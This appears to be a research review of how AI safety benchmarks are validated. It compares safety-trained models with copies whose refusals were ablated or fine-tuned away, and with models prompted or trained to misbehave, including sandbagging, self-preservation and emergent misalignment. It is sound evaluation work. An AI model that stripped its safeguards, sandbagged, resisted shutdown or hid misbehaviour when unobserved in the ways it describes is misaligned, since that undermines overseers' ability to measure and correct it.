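Capability tests can miss changes in a model's inclinations. To look for such changes, Fafuła chose a task that no model had a reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its decision. Five samples for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks made 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 for two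 original models and their edited copies.

Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a steady difference between two models reading the same evidence reflects inclination rather than skill. Because the original models never refused the task, the edit had no refusals to remove, and anything it changed was a side effect.

The edited models bet on a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen3-30B (5.0 to 9.7). The gap appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when they argued against themselves. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. General damage is unlikely to explain these differences, because every model produced valid output every time and Qwen did equally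 well before and after the edit on all of Fafuła's instruction-following checks.

Only the optimism result confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had registered in advance. The study also covers one task in one language, and both edited models came from the same uploader, huihui-ai. It is reasonable evidence that the edit changes more than refusal, but weak evidence about what else it changes. Optimism about Polish shares won't affect a refusal score, but it might well affect the score on a test where an AI agent has to decide whether an action is too risky. The edited model could look reckless on that test even if its willingness to refuse had no effect on the score.

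A mismatched chat template, unrelated to the edit, nearly spoiled Fafuła's comparison of the edited Gemma with the original. Every chat model comes with a template that turns the conversation into the single text that the model reads. The uploader had packaged the edited model with an older template, which wrapped the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes, so the two models were reading different prompts. Fafuła caught this by comparing the number of tokens that each model received. He discarded the run and collected all of the edited model's decisions again with the original's template.

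An earlier pilot also had a mismatch, because the two models' weights had been compressed with different software. The pilot suggested that removing refusal also removes low-confidence decisions, but in the clean data the share of such decisions in Gemma rose from 16% to 30%. Faults like these are particularly serious for a safety benchmark. If the template garbles safety instructions in the system prompt, the control may misbehave partly because it never received them properly.

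### Damaged model organisms

Model organisms go through more invasive changes, since their makers train them to behave badly. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) compared existing organisms with the models they came from, using MMLU, IFEval, XSTest, perplexity on web text, and a measure of how consistently a model chooses between options. Most organisms kept their MMLU scores. But they did considerably worse at following instructions, their perplexity rose, and nearly all of them became much less consistent in their preferences. No organism came close to the model it came from on the full set of tests.

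Some of the failures were easy to see. One organism based on Qwen3-14B, from a collection called AuditBench, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. Other organisms repeated details from their training material. Of 18,584 responses from one group, 15.2% mentioned a fictional model or laboratory that appeared throughout the training documents. The team reviewed 300 of these responses and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs, given in reply to prompts unrelated to AI.

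In the discussion below the post, one of AuditBench's developers disputed the word "fried". The team had deliberately trained the organisms without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning sections, and had hardly used the Qwen versions. This developer thought the organisms were still about as good at being assistants as before, but with quirks more conspicuous than ideal. The post is an informal note on two to three weeks of work. But even if the developer is right, conspicuous quirks are a problem in a positive control. A test for hidden motives might flag an organism because it keeps mentioning a fictional laboratory, and would then miss a model that has the same motives but doesn't mention one.

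Poor instruction-following can distort a score in either direction. If a benchmark requires the model to label records "safe" or "unsafe" and counts anything else as an error, a model that ignores the format will look less safe than it is. If the benchmark instead counts harmful actions, a model that can't format a command will look safer.

Surgical trials handle a similar problem by giving some patients a sham operation. The equivalent here would be to remove a random direction from the model's activations instead of the refusal direction, or to fine-tune the model on the same amount of harmless text. If the sham version scores about the same as the original and the unsafe version scores much lower, general damage is a poor explanation for the drop. If both score lower, the benchmark is at least partly measuring damage.

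### Choosing a reference model

| Reference model | Purity | Availability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Potentially the highest, if the developer changed only the safety training, but outsiders can't easily confirm this | Mostly inside the company that built it | Shows how the developer's own model behaves without its safeguards |
| Refusal-ablated model | No new training data, but side effects on truthfulness and judgement | Anyone can download one, though quality varies a lot | People really use these models, but few ordinary releases are this compliant |
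| Safeguard-removing fine-tune | Usually the lowest, because the new data can change style and knowledge too | Anyone with the weights can make or download one | Close to what someone misusing an open model might build |

How realistic a control must be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which put an upper limit on how hard a problem could be and needn't be very realistic, from organisms that should resemble the real thing closely enough for researchers to learn about it. Similarly, a crude control is enough to test whether a benchmark works at all, but testing whether it would catch the next badly trained commercial model requires a control that resembles such a model.

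### Is a pure edit the best substitute?

Yoon and colleagues make the most detailed case for refusal-ablated models. They wanted to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages, so they needed an unsafe counterpart for each of four large models. They rule out the raw model from before instruction training because it often can't hold a coherent conversation. They would ideally use a helpful-only checkpoint, trained without any safety data but otherwise just as capable. However, developers withhold these checkpoints and typically build them as tools for attacking their own systems, so they aren't guaranteed to be entirely free of safety training.

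The remaining candidates are open models that somebody has modified. After removing refusal, many people fine-tune the model to repair the damage. Yoon and colleagues reject this because the new data could change the answers in ways unrelated to safety, and nobody could separate the two effects. Removing refusal without fine-tuning afterwards uses no new training data. They conclude that a model edited this way is the most rigorous stand-in available, and that its knowledge and ability to follow instructions remain intact.

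The argument against extra fine-tuning is sound, but the claim that the edit leaves everything else intact is too strong, given the losses on TruthfulQA and the shifts that Fafuła found. An edit can introduce a confound even though it adds no training data. All four of Yoon and colleagues' edited models also came from huihui-ai, and Fafuła notes that this uploader's exact procedure isn't fully public. Outsiders therefore have to take it partly on trust that these edits changed only what they were meant to change.

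Yoon and colleagues tested for side effects. On a multilingual test of general ability, they measured the gap in score between each original model and its edited copy in every language, and compared it with the gap in English. On average the two gaps differed by only 0.56 to 1.93 points, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the edit didn't harm some languages much more than English, which is what their study needed. It is weaker evidence on whether a model would make a good positive control, because damage that was equal in every language would cancel out of this comparison but could still change a safety score.

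For their second test, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no instruction training, on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One version also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary instructions. The second version is unaligned because it never had safety training, so they didn't need to edit it to remove refusal. A judge compared the two versions' answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The unaligned version's win rate was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages. The edited Qwen3-32B's corresponding win rates against its original were 57.4% and 47.9%.

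Both methods found an effect in the same direction, with the largest loss in English. Their results differed for Chinese, where the unaligned model's win rate was 41.5% in the newly trained pair and 55.6% in the edited one. Yoon and colleagues think this is because Alibaba gave its released model a lot of safety training in Chinese. That is plausible, but the pairs also differ in size and training recipe, and the experiment can't rule out a side effect of the edit. The newly trained models also produced such garbled Korean that Yoon and colleagues had to leave the language out.

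For a benchmark that measures refusal, a pure edit is probably good enough. If the original complies with 5% of harmful requests and the edited copy with 90%, a slight loss of truthfulness or a tendency to favour rising shares can't plausibly account for the difference. An edit is much harder to justify for benchmarks of honesty, risky decisions or the quality of advice, because its side effects could be as large as the difference the researcher is trying to detect. A developer with a helpful-only model should use it for those. Outsiders can run both a refusal-ablated model and a fine-tuned one. The two are likely to have different side effects, so if a benchmark flags both, side effects are less likely to be the reason.

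## Experiments that pair a safety-trained model with its refusal-removed version

Few published experiments have used a matched pair to check whether a safety test works. The most thorough is Gautam and colleagues' validation of SimpleAudit. They had in mind a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models when no safety benchmark exists in Norwegian.

### How SimpleAudit scores a model

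The judge grades each conversation from 0 (worst) to 4. If there are N scenarios and sᵢ is the grade for scenario i,

Score = 100 / (4N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).

The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0. A model that gets a 3 on all eight scenarios and a model that gets six 4s and two 0s both score 75, but their critical rates are 0% and 25%. An agency would probably want to know about the two conversations that went badly wrong.

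Gautam and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 35B parameters, each in its safety-trained form and in a refusal-ablated form published by someone else. The auditors and judges came from the same family, which also includes a 122B model, and neither could be smaller than the tested model. They ran each combination of tested model, auditor and judge ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. They used GPT-5 as a reference for comparing judges and auditors but kept it out of the validation itself, because they want agencies to be able to run the tool without sending data to an outside company.

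### Do the scores separate the pairs?

Gautam and colleagues measured separation with AUROC, the chance that a random safe run outscores a random unsafe one. They calculated it separately for each model size, because a pooled figure would partly reflect differences in capability. The table covers the two judges they considered reliable.

| Judge | Auditor | 4B pair | 9B pair | 35B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
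| 35B | 35B | 0.970 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 35B | 122B | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| 122B | 35B | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 122B | 122B | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

With ten safe and ten unsafe runs there are 100 comparisons, so each comparison is worth 0.01. The 0.980 in the bottom row comes from one safe run that scored within the range of the ablated runs. The lowest figure, 0.890, has a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.00. The perfect scores have an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, which overstates the certainty because the method resamples the observed runs and can't produce an overlap that isn't in them.

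The tool clearly passed, although all three pairs belong to one model family. Gautam and colleagues don't separately report how often the edited models refuse. If the tool had failed, this would have been a serious gap, because nobody could have told whether the tool or the edit was at fault. Since it passed, the main doubt is whether something other than refusal separated the models. The edited files were uploaded by HauhauCS and the originals by Unsloth, and this kind of packaging mismatch spoiled Fafuła's first comparison. A packaging fault alone is unlikely to have separated the models so cleanly at three sizes, but it could have contributed.

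### Why a stronger auditor can reduce separation

With the 35B judge, replacing the 35B auditor with the 122B auditor lowered AUROC for all three pairs. For the smallest pair, it fell from 0.970 to 0.890. This seems odd, since a more capable auditor should be better at finding unsafe behaviour.

Gautam and colleagues explain that the ablated models' scores can't fall much further because they are already near the bottom of the scale. The stronger auditor presses harder, which lowers the safe models' scores and brings them closer to the ablated models' scores. Suppose that with a gentle auditor the safe runs score between 50 and 70 and the ablated runs between 10 and 25. A tougher auditor might lower the safe runs to between 20 and 45 and leave the ablated runs unchanged. The ranges would then overlap and AUROC would be lower, even though the tougher auditor had correctly shown that the safe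 model gives way under pressure.

A researcher who chose the auditor with the highest AUROC would therefore tend to choose the gentler one. Gautam and colleagues use AUROC to test whether the tool as a whole can separate safe from unsafe models, and they advise against using AUROC to choose between auditors. The strongest auditor isn't the best choice either. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the safe models' scores were nearly identical. That may suit someone looking for failures, but it doesn't help an agency decide which model to buy. Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor about as capable as the models being compared and, by default, using the same model as the judge, which saves money.

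The AUROC figures alone are weak evidence for this explanation. The intervals for 0.970 and 0.890 overlap heavily, and with the 122B judge, the stronger auditor raised the smallest pair's AUROC from 0.955 to 1.000. The scores are better evidence, because Gautam and colleagues found that the 122B auditor consistently led to lower scores than the 35B one, across model sizes and for both safe and ablated versions.

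### Does the score depend mainly on the tested model?

A tool might separate a pair and still depend mostly on who asks the questions and who marks the answers. To check this, Gautam and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the score from the identity of the tested model, the auditor and the judge. For each of these factors they report

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual),

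where SS_factor is the variation in scores that the factor accounts for and SS_residual is the variation that none of the three explains. These are not shares of a single total, so they can add up to more than 1.

| Factor | All tested models | Safety-trained only | Refusal-ablated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

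The tested model matters most in every column. When all the models are included, its 95% interval (0.41 to 0.62) lies above those of the auditor (0.21 to 0.39) and the judge (0.18 to 0.34). Among safety-trained models alone, the lead is much smaller, and the intervals for the tested model and the auditor just touch. That column is the closest to an agency's comparison of released models, so the choice of auditor could matter a lot in practice. Allowing GPT-5 to act as auditor and judge also shrinks the lead, to about 0.46 for the tested model against 0.39 for the auditor.

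These numbers probably overstate how much changing the judge matters. Gautam and colleagues think much of the disagreement between judges is about how harshly to score, though they didn't measure how much. If a judge takes ten points off every model's score, the gap between any two models stays the same, whereas a different auditor changes the conversation and so can change the gap.

This requirement is easier to meet than it might seem. The tested models in the two right-hand columns differ only in size, so a tool that measured only capability could produce the same pattern. The check on variation is useful only together with the check on separation.

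### Do the scores settle down?

In the last check, Gautam and colleagues drew smaller sets from the ten runs and measured how far each set's average was from the average of all ten. For a single scenario on a safety-trained model, the typical gap was 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 points with nine. Ablated models needed fewer runs to give a stable average, with a gap below 2 points for three or more runs.

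The 0.9 figure makes the scores look steadier than they are, because the smaller sets come from the same ten runs as the average they are compared with. The single-run gap of 8.3 points is a better guide. If runs are independent, it implies that the average of ten new runs would typically differ from the long-run average for that scenario by about 2.8 points. Averaging over eight scenarios with independent errors would reduce the difference to about one point. Ten runs therefore seem to be enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that interest Gautam and colleagues.

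They then used the tool to compare two families of released models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6. At 1 billion, the gap was 0.8 points, which is within the noise. Results also varied by topic. Borealis did best on healthcare and public services, but on questions about language it had a higher critical rate than Gemma at three of the four sizes.

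The positive control only partly covers this comparison. The validation used eight scenarios and only Qwen3.5 models, and under Gautam and colleagues' own rule, changing the set of scenarios creates a new instrument. Testing a refusal-ablated Gemma 3 on all 36 scenarios would have addressed most of this problem.

### The same checks on Petri

Gautam and colleagues also applied their three checks to Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. Petri's auditor also questions a model over several turns, but Anthropic designed the tool to find strange behaviour for people to investigate, not to produce a single score. Its judge rates each transcript on 38 dimensions, such as "concerning" and "admirable".

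"Concerning" passed all three checks. It separated the safe and ablated models with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all 12 combinations of judge, auditor and model size, and 1.00 in ten of them. The tested model also accounted for more of the variation than the auditor or the judge. Its partial η² across all models was 0.20, which is surprisingly low for a score that separates the pairs almost perfectly. Gautam and colleagues list possible reasons why Petri's figures differ from SimpleAudit's but say their experiment can't show which is right.

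Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the tested model but had little to do with safety. The dimension passed the check on variation, with a partial η² of about 0.5 for the tested model and below 0.03 for the auditor and the judge. But its AUROC was 0.83 for the 4B pair, 0.39 for the 9B pair and 0.54 for the 35B pair, where 0.5 is chance. Smaller models behaved more bizarrely than larger ones, whether or not they still refused harmful requests.

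Ablated models did score lower on "admirable", but the judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in scores as the tested model, with a partial η² of 0.26 against 0.20 across all models. This isn't very surprising for such a vague word. The intervals overlap, and Gautam and colleagues conclude only that they haven't shown the tested model to be the main influence.

Most of the other dimensions showed little. Thirteen of the 38 never registered anything on these scenarios, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts, and three were active but didn't vary clearly with either safety or model size. Of the remaining 14, four varied only with safety, four only with size, and six with both. Averaging all 38 into a "Petri score" would mostly add noise and capability effects.

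Even a dimension that passes all three checks may be a poor measure of safety. "Needs attention" passed them all, although it is a distractor, which Petri's makers didn't intend as a measure of anything. It and another distractor, "disappointing", were among the three dimensions that responded most strongly to the removal of refusal.

Gautam and colleagues say that a natural next step is to try their checks on deliberately bad instruments and to compare the scores with human judgement, neither of which they had done. Some of Petri's dimensions failed the checks, which shows that the checks can reject an instrument, but nobody designed those dimensions to exploit weaknesses in the checks. A program that counted apologies would be a harder test. It would probably separate every matched pair, depend mainly on the tested model and give stable results, even though it would reward a model for refusing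 harmless requests.

They also acknowledge that SimpleAudit does nothing to stop a model from recognising that it is being audited, though they don't know whether this matters for models of the size they tested.

### Scores on standard refusal benchmarks

Published scores for uncensored models on the standard refusal benchmarks are scarce, and most are by-products of research on attacks. One of the more useful sets is in Halloran's *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026). He measured how often six open models refused the 323 harmful requests in his version of StrongREJECT, then repeated the test on two altered versions of each model, one with refusal ablated and one fine-tuned to remove its safeguards.

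| Model | Original refuses | Ablated copy refuses | Fine-tune refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 9.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 22.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 81.2% | 70.6% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 26.2% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 26.5% | 28.8% |

The refusal rate fell in all 12 comparisons, so StrongREJECT is sensitive to missing safeguards. Among the ablated copies, the drop ranged from 10.6 points for Qwen3-4B Thinking to 88.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

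The small drop in refusals for the Qwen3-4B Thinking pair was due to the edit rather than to StrongREJECT. With the same prompts and grader, the fine-tuned version of that model had a refusal rate of 34.8%, so the benchmark could register a large drop. A researcher who had run only the edited pair might have concluded that the benchmark was weak. This is a good reason to make the unsafe model in two different ways, since one of them may fail.

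The two models at the bottom of the table, both reasoning models, are poor controls for another reason. They refused fewer than half of the harmful requests before editing, so there was much less refusal to remove.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a HarmBench success rate above 90% on a refusal-ablated Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a low rate on the original. The criminal-law study found a much smaller rise, to 55.5%, on a different model. Scores for uncensored models on SORRY-Bench, another well-known refusal benchmark, are hard to find, though some may exist. Benchmark developers could easily fill this gap by including a refusal-ablated model in their results.

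### A bad judge can pass the control

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters when the responses stay the same. They collected answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Each model answered once with its refusal ablated and once intact but under GCG, an automated attack that alters the prompt. Eight automatic evaluators then judged all the responses: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o.

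All eight evaluators rated the ablated models 58 to 91 points more harmful than the attacked ones, so all of them would have passed if this had been a positive control.

The evaluators did much worse on the intact models. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses from these models by hand and counted 48 as harmful. OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35 of these and flagged 45 others that she considered harmless. Many of those 45 were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The tool's agreement with her labels was only 0.21, where 0 is chance. Its scores still differed by at least 58 points between the ablated and attacked versions of each model.

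The errors mattered when Wan and colleagues compared the safety of the two intact models. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The Moderation tool gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama-3 look less safe. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-3 look safer, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Evaluators can therefore agree completely about an extreme control but rank two ordinary models in opposite orders.

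One person did the hand labelling, and Wan and colleagues don't treat the labels as ground truth. They also didn't hand-label any of the ablated models' responses, so it is unclear whether the real gap is closer to 58 or 91 points.

### Models that keep refusing after the edit

When an edited model still refuses, it can be hard to tell whether the model is robust or the edit was poor. This problem affects the main result of *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, in which Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues asked which kinds of safety training survive the removal of refusal.

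Agnihotri and colleagues made an ablated counterpart of each of ten models and gave all 20 models the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six of the ten were versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, from a project called Safety Pretraining, which tries to build safety into the text a model first learns from instead of adding it afterwards. One version learned from raw data and another only from text that a classifier had rated as safe. The others added various combinations of unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags that mark harmful content, and examples of refusals. The remaining four models were the ordinary SmolLM2, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4-9B.

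With GPT-5 as the judge, the ordinary SmolLM2 and Llama-3.3 refused far less often after the edit, and GLM-4 refused somewhat less often. The version of SmolLM2 with safe text and rewritten passages, but no tags or example refusals, refused the largest number of harmful prompts before the edit and lost many of those refusals afterwards. Versions that had tags or example refusals as well as the rewritten passages lost fewer refusals. The version with all the ingredients changed least and still refused most harmful prompts. The models rarely refused harmless prompts before or after the edit.

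Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is harder to remove when training spreads it over several kinds of signal, which is plausible. They also claim that refusal-only training is the most fragile, but they did not test this. None of the ten models had example refusals as its only safety training, and the one that combined them with rewritten passages was among the more robust.

Qwen3-14B lost no refusals after the edit, which casts doubt on the whole set of results. Other people have made Qwen3 models that hardly refuse anything, including the edited Qwen3-30B that Fafuła tested, so refusals can be removed from this family. More likely, this edit missed the relevant direction in Qwen3-14B. If it did, it might also have missed it in the SmolLM2 versions that seemed robust.

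Arditi and colleagues find the refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Agnihotri and colleagues say that they instead centred each group of activations on its own average, combined the groups, and took the direction of greatest variation. But centring each group separately removes the difference between the two averages, which is what Arditi and colleagues use. If the description is accurate, the method finds the direction in which prompts of the same kind differ most, and this may or may not have much to do with refusal. The edit clearly worked on some of the models, but a model that kept refusing might well have stopped after a better edit.

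The samples were also small, and the paper gives no error bars. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 75% requires about 97 harmful prompts per model, roughly twice as many as the paper used.

### Which judges saw the change

Agnihotri and colleagues also compared judges, checking them against labels from two people. They labelled all 20 models' answers to only ten of the prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and agreed on 195 of the 200.

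GPT-5 matched the human labels best, with a correlation of about 0.98. GLM-4 reached 0.79, and a simple search for refusal phrases reached 0.75. The smaller open judges were weaker or inconsistent, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had a negative correlation. These correlations compare the number of refusals each judge counted per model, not its verdict on each response. They may somewhat overstate agreement, because two judges could each count five refusals but in different responses.

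The judges' errors could have hidden the effect of the edit. When SmolLM2, GLM-4 and Qwen3 judged their own families' responses to harmful prompts, they labelled nearly all of them as refusals, including some that GPT-5 labelled as compliance. Such a judge could make a benchmark appear unable to detect missing safeguards, even if replacing the judge would fix the problem. Several judges instead counted too few refusals from edited models, which would exaggerate the effect. As in Young's tests, answers that combined a warning with substantive help were a common source of error.

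### Measuring compliance and knowledge together

A model that agrees to help with a dangerous request may not know enough to be much help. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately, before and after removing safeguards from open models of the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. For willingness, they used StrongREJECT's grader to judge answers to their own set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. For knowledge, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test on related subjects whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They multiplied the two:

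effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

Removing safeguards usually greatly increased compliance but hardly changed accuracy. Larger models knew more, so the gap between the original and the version without safeguards grew with size. Fine-tuning noticeably worsened the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions, while ablation mostly didn't, which supports using ablated models as the cleaner control.

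WMDP correctly gave nearly the same score to both models in a pair, because safety training had not removed the knowledge it tests. WMDP does not measure refusal, so a WMDP score is not evidence that a model's refusal training works. The combined measure does separate the pairs, but its scale is slightly misleading. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing and complies with every request would score about 0.25 rather than zero.

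Some pairs were unusable. The original version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with most of the dangerous requests, and the version fine-tuned on harmful examples complied with fewer, so an accurate benchmark should rate the "unsafe" version as safer. The fine-tuning probably damaged such a small model, since the quality of its ordinary answers fell too. Dombrowski and colleagues also couldn't find a usable refusal direction in this model.

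They also fine-tuned models on a dataset that contained only safe responses, and this greatly raised the Llama models' compliance with dangerous requests. This complicates the use of harmless fine-tuning as a sham treatment. A researcher might fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful data and another on harmless data, see both score badly on a safety benchmark, and conclude that the benchmark detects general damage rather than missing safeguards, even though both copies might be unsafe. The sham copy therefore needs its own manipulation check, just as the control does.

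## Developers' tests with helpful-only models and models made to misbehave

Developers of a safety evaluation can get a positive control by telling an ordinary model to misbehave, without editing its weights. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used this method to check *Bloom*, Anthropic's tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as flattery. Petri, the Anthropic tool that Gautam and colleagues tested on matched pairs, looks for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and writes scenarios meant to draw it out. A second model plays the user and any software tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

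Gupta and colleagues wrote ten system prompts, each giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 one odd habit. They ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. They hid the system prompt from the judge and from the model playing the user, so neither could spot the prompted model by reading its instructions.

Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten habits. In Anthropic's published results, deference to users rose from about 0% to about 44%, and a habit called "defend objects" from near 0% to about 70%. Flattery was close to 100% in the prompted model.

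The exception was self-promotion, for which the ordinary model's rate was about 65% and the prompted model's about 57% when Bloom had example transcripts to work from. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model really did promote itself about as much as the prompted one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect. This explanation is plausible, but Bloom's makers offered it after a disappointing result. They could have tested it by telling the model never to promote itself. A sharp drop in the rate would have shown that Bloom can detect self-promotion.

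Testing the prompted models also showed that GPT-5, one candidate for playing the user, barely drew out a habit called "increasing pep". With GPT-5 as the user, the prompted and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 when other models played the user. A developer who had tested only ordinary models would have seen a low score and had no reason to suspect a problem with GPT-5.

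Bloom's makers also released scores for 16 models on four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, long-running sabotage on instruction, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favour. None of these is among the ten habits. Flattery, which is one of the ten, is close to sycophancy, but none of them is much like self-preservation. The self-preservation test gave Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 85% and Opus 4.5 a rate of 10%, so it distinguishes between models, but this doesn't show that it measures self-preservation. Writing four more system prompts, one for each behaviour, would have been an easy way to check.

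### Checking Bloom's judge by hand

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed most closely with theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that both put the transcripts in the same order. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 0.23. Opus 4.1 was most reliable on transcripts with very high or very low scores, which suits a measure that depends only on whether a score reaches 7.

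Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judging prompts around the Claude models' mistakes, which somewhat favours those models in the comparison. The sample is also small, with 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, or about three each. The 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. A judge that was very poor at recognising one behaviour could still have a high overall correlation.

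### Is a model told to misbehave too easy to catch?

Prompted controls take almost no work to make, and a developer can make one even for a closed model. The two versions of the model have identical weights, so comparing them avoids the damage that training often does to model organisms.

A model instructed to misbehave may do so openly and often because it has no reason to hide, unlike a model that has learned to behave badly only when nobody is looking. The test's makers may also write the system prompt and the judge's instructions from the same description of the behaviour. The instructed model then shows exactly the version of the behaviour that the judge is looking for, and the test might miss a model that flatters people in a less obvious way.

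Some of Bloom's controls were less extreme, with the prompted models' rates ranging from about 12% to 67% for animal welfare, contextual optimism, emotional bonding and research sandbagging (doing deliberately poor research). Even so, most of the gaps were far larger than the differences that matter between released models. By the usual sample-size formula, a test with 150 conversations per model can reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from about 15%, but not from 8%.

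*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work rather than safety, shows how much the difficulty of a control matters. Its makers planted errors in answers that cite web pages, then counted how many each of three versions of their judge caught.

| Planted error | Number planted | Single-prompt judge | Rubric-only judge | Full judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation swapped for one on an unrelated subject | 116 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
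| Citation swapped for one on the same site | 117 | 77.8% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Figure changed | 120 | 74.2% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| Name of a person or thing changed | 119 | 73.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |

When the planted errors were changed names, the single-prompt judge missed 26% of them and the full judge missed 9%. The single-prompt judge did as well as the full one on the easiest kind of error, so a test with only those errors would not have shown this difference. The full judge also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered answers, though some of these may have contained real mistakes. Unaltered answers were needed in the test because a judge that flagged everything would have caught every planted error.

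The same approach would work for prompted models. A developer could write one prompt that makes a model flatter everyone, a second that makes it flatter only people who seem unsure of themselves, and a third that also tells it to be subtle. A model given only the crudest prompt is too easy a control, but the later prompts would make the flattery harder to detect. Even then, a prompted model will probably never be a good substitute for a model that misbehaves for reasons of its own and tries to conceal it.

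### Testing an answer key

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of prompted control. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing varying amounts of discussion of AI misbehaviour, then measured how *misaligned* the models were, meaning how inclined they were to act against what their developers wanted. For this they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios based on AI safety texts. Each scenario offers one aligned and one misaligned action, and the score is the share of misaligned choices. They presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for the first or second option wouldn't affect the score.

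They then gave the questions to GPT-5.2 with two different system prompts. The model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to "indicate what a misaligned AI model would choose".

The second prompt instructs GPT-5.2 to pick out the misaligned answer, as a student might in an ethics exam. This doesn't make the model misaligned, so the 99% shows that the answer key is clear. GPT-5.2's answers differed from the key on only about 40 questions. Tice and colleagues conclude that their questions accurately measure obvious forms of misalignment. They wanted obvious questions because they were testing small models.

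This clarity is a drawback when testing a more capable model. A model that can find the misaligned answer 99% of the time can avoid it just as reliably, whatever it would do in a real situation, so GPT-5.2's score of under 1% is weak evidence that it is aligned.

In the run with the good-assistant prompt, GPT-5.2's few "wrong" answers also pointed to doubtful questions. In one scenario, an AI has information that would help solve a safety problem but could share it only through a channel it isn't authorised to use. The answer key counts sharing the information as aligned and staying within its role as misaligned. GPT-5.2 stayed within its role, which many safety researchers would prefer. Tice and colleagues accept that such questions are ambiguous.

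### Models trained into misalignment

Tice and colleagues' other control was closer to a real unsafe model. They fine-tuned four of their own models, each on three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions from earlier work, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and confirmed that the fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment. The models also scored substantially higher for misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than they had before fine-tuning.

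The increase could also come from damage to the model. A model that could no longer understand the questions would answer at random and score 50%. With the good-assistant prompt, the best original model scored 9% on the main set of questions and one trained on ordinary web text scored 34%, so random answering would raise both scores. A score well above 50% would rule out this explanation, because random answers would not favor the misaligned option.

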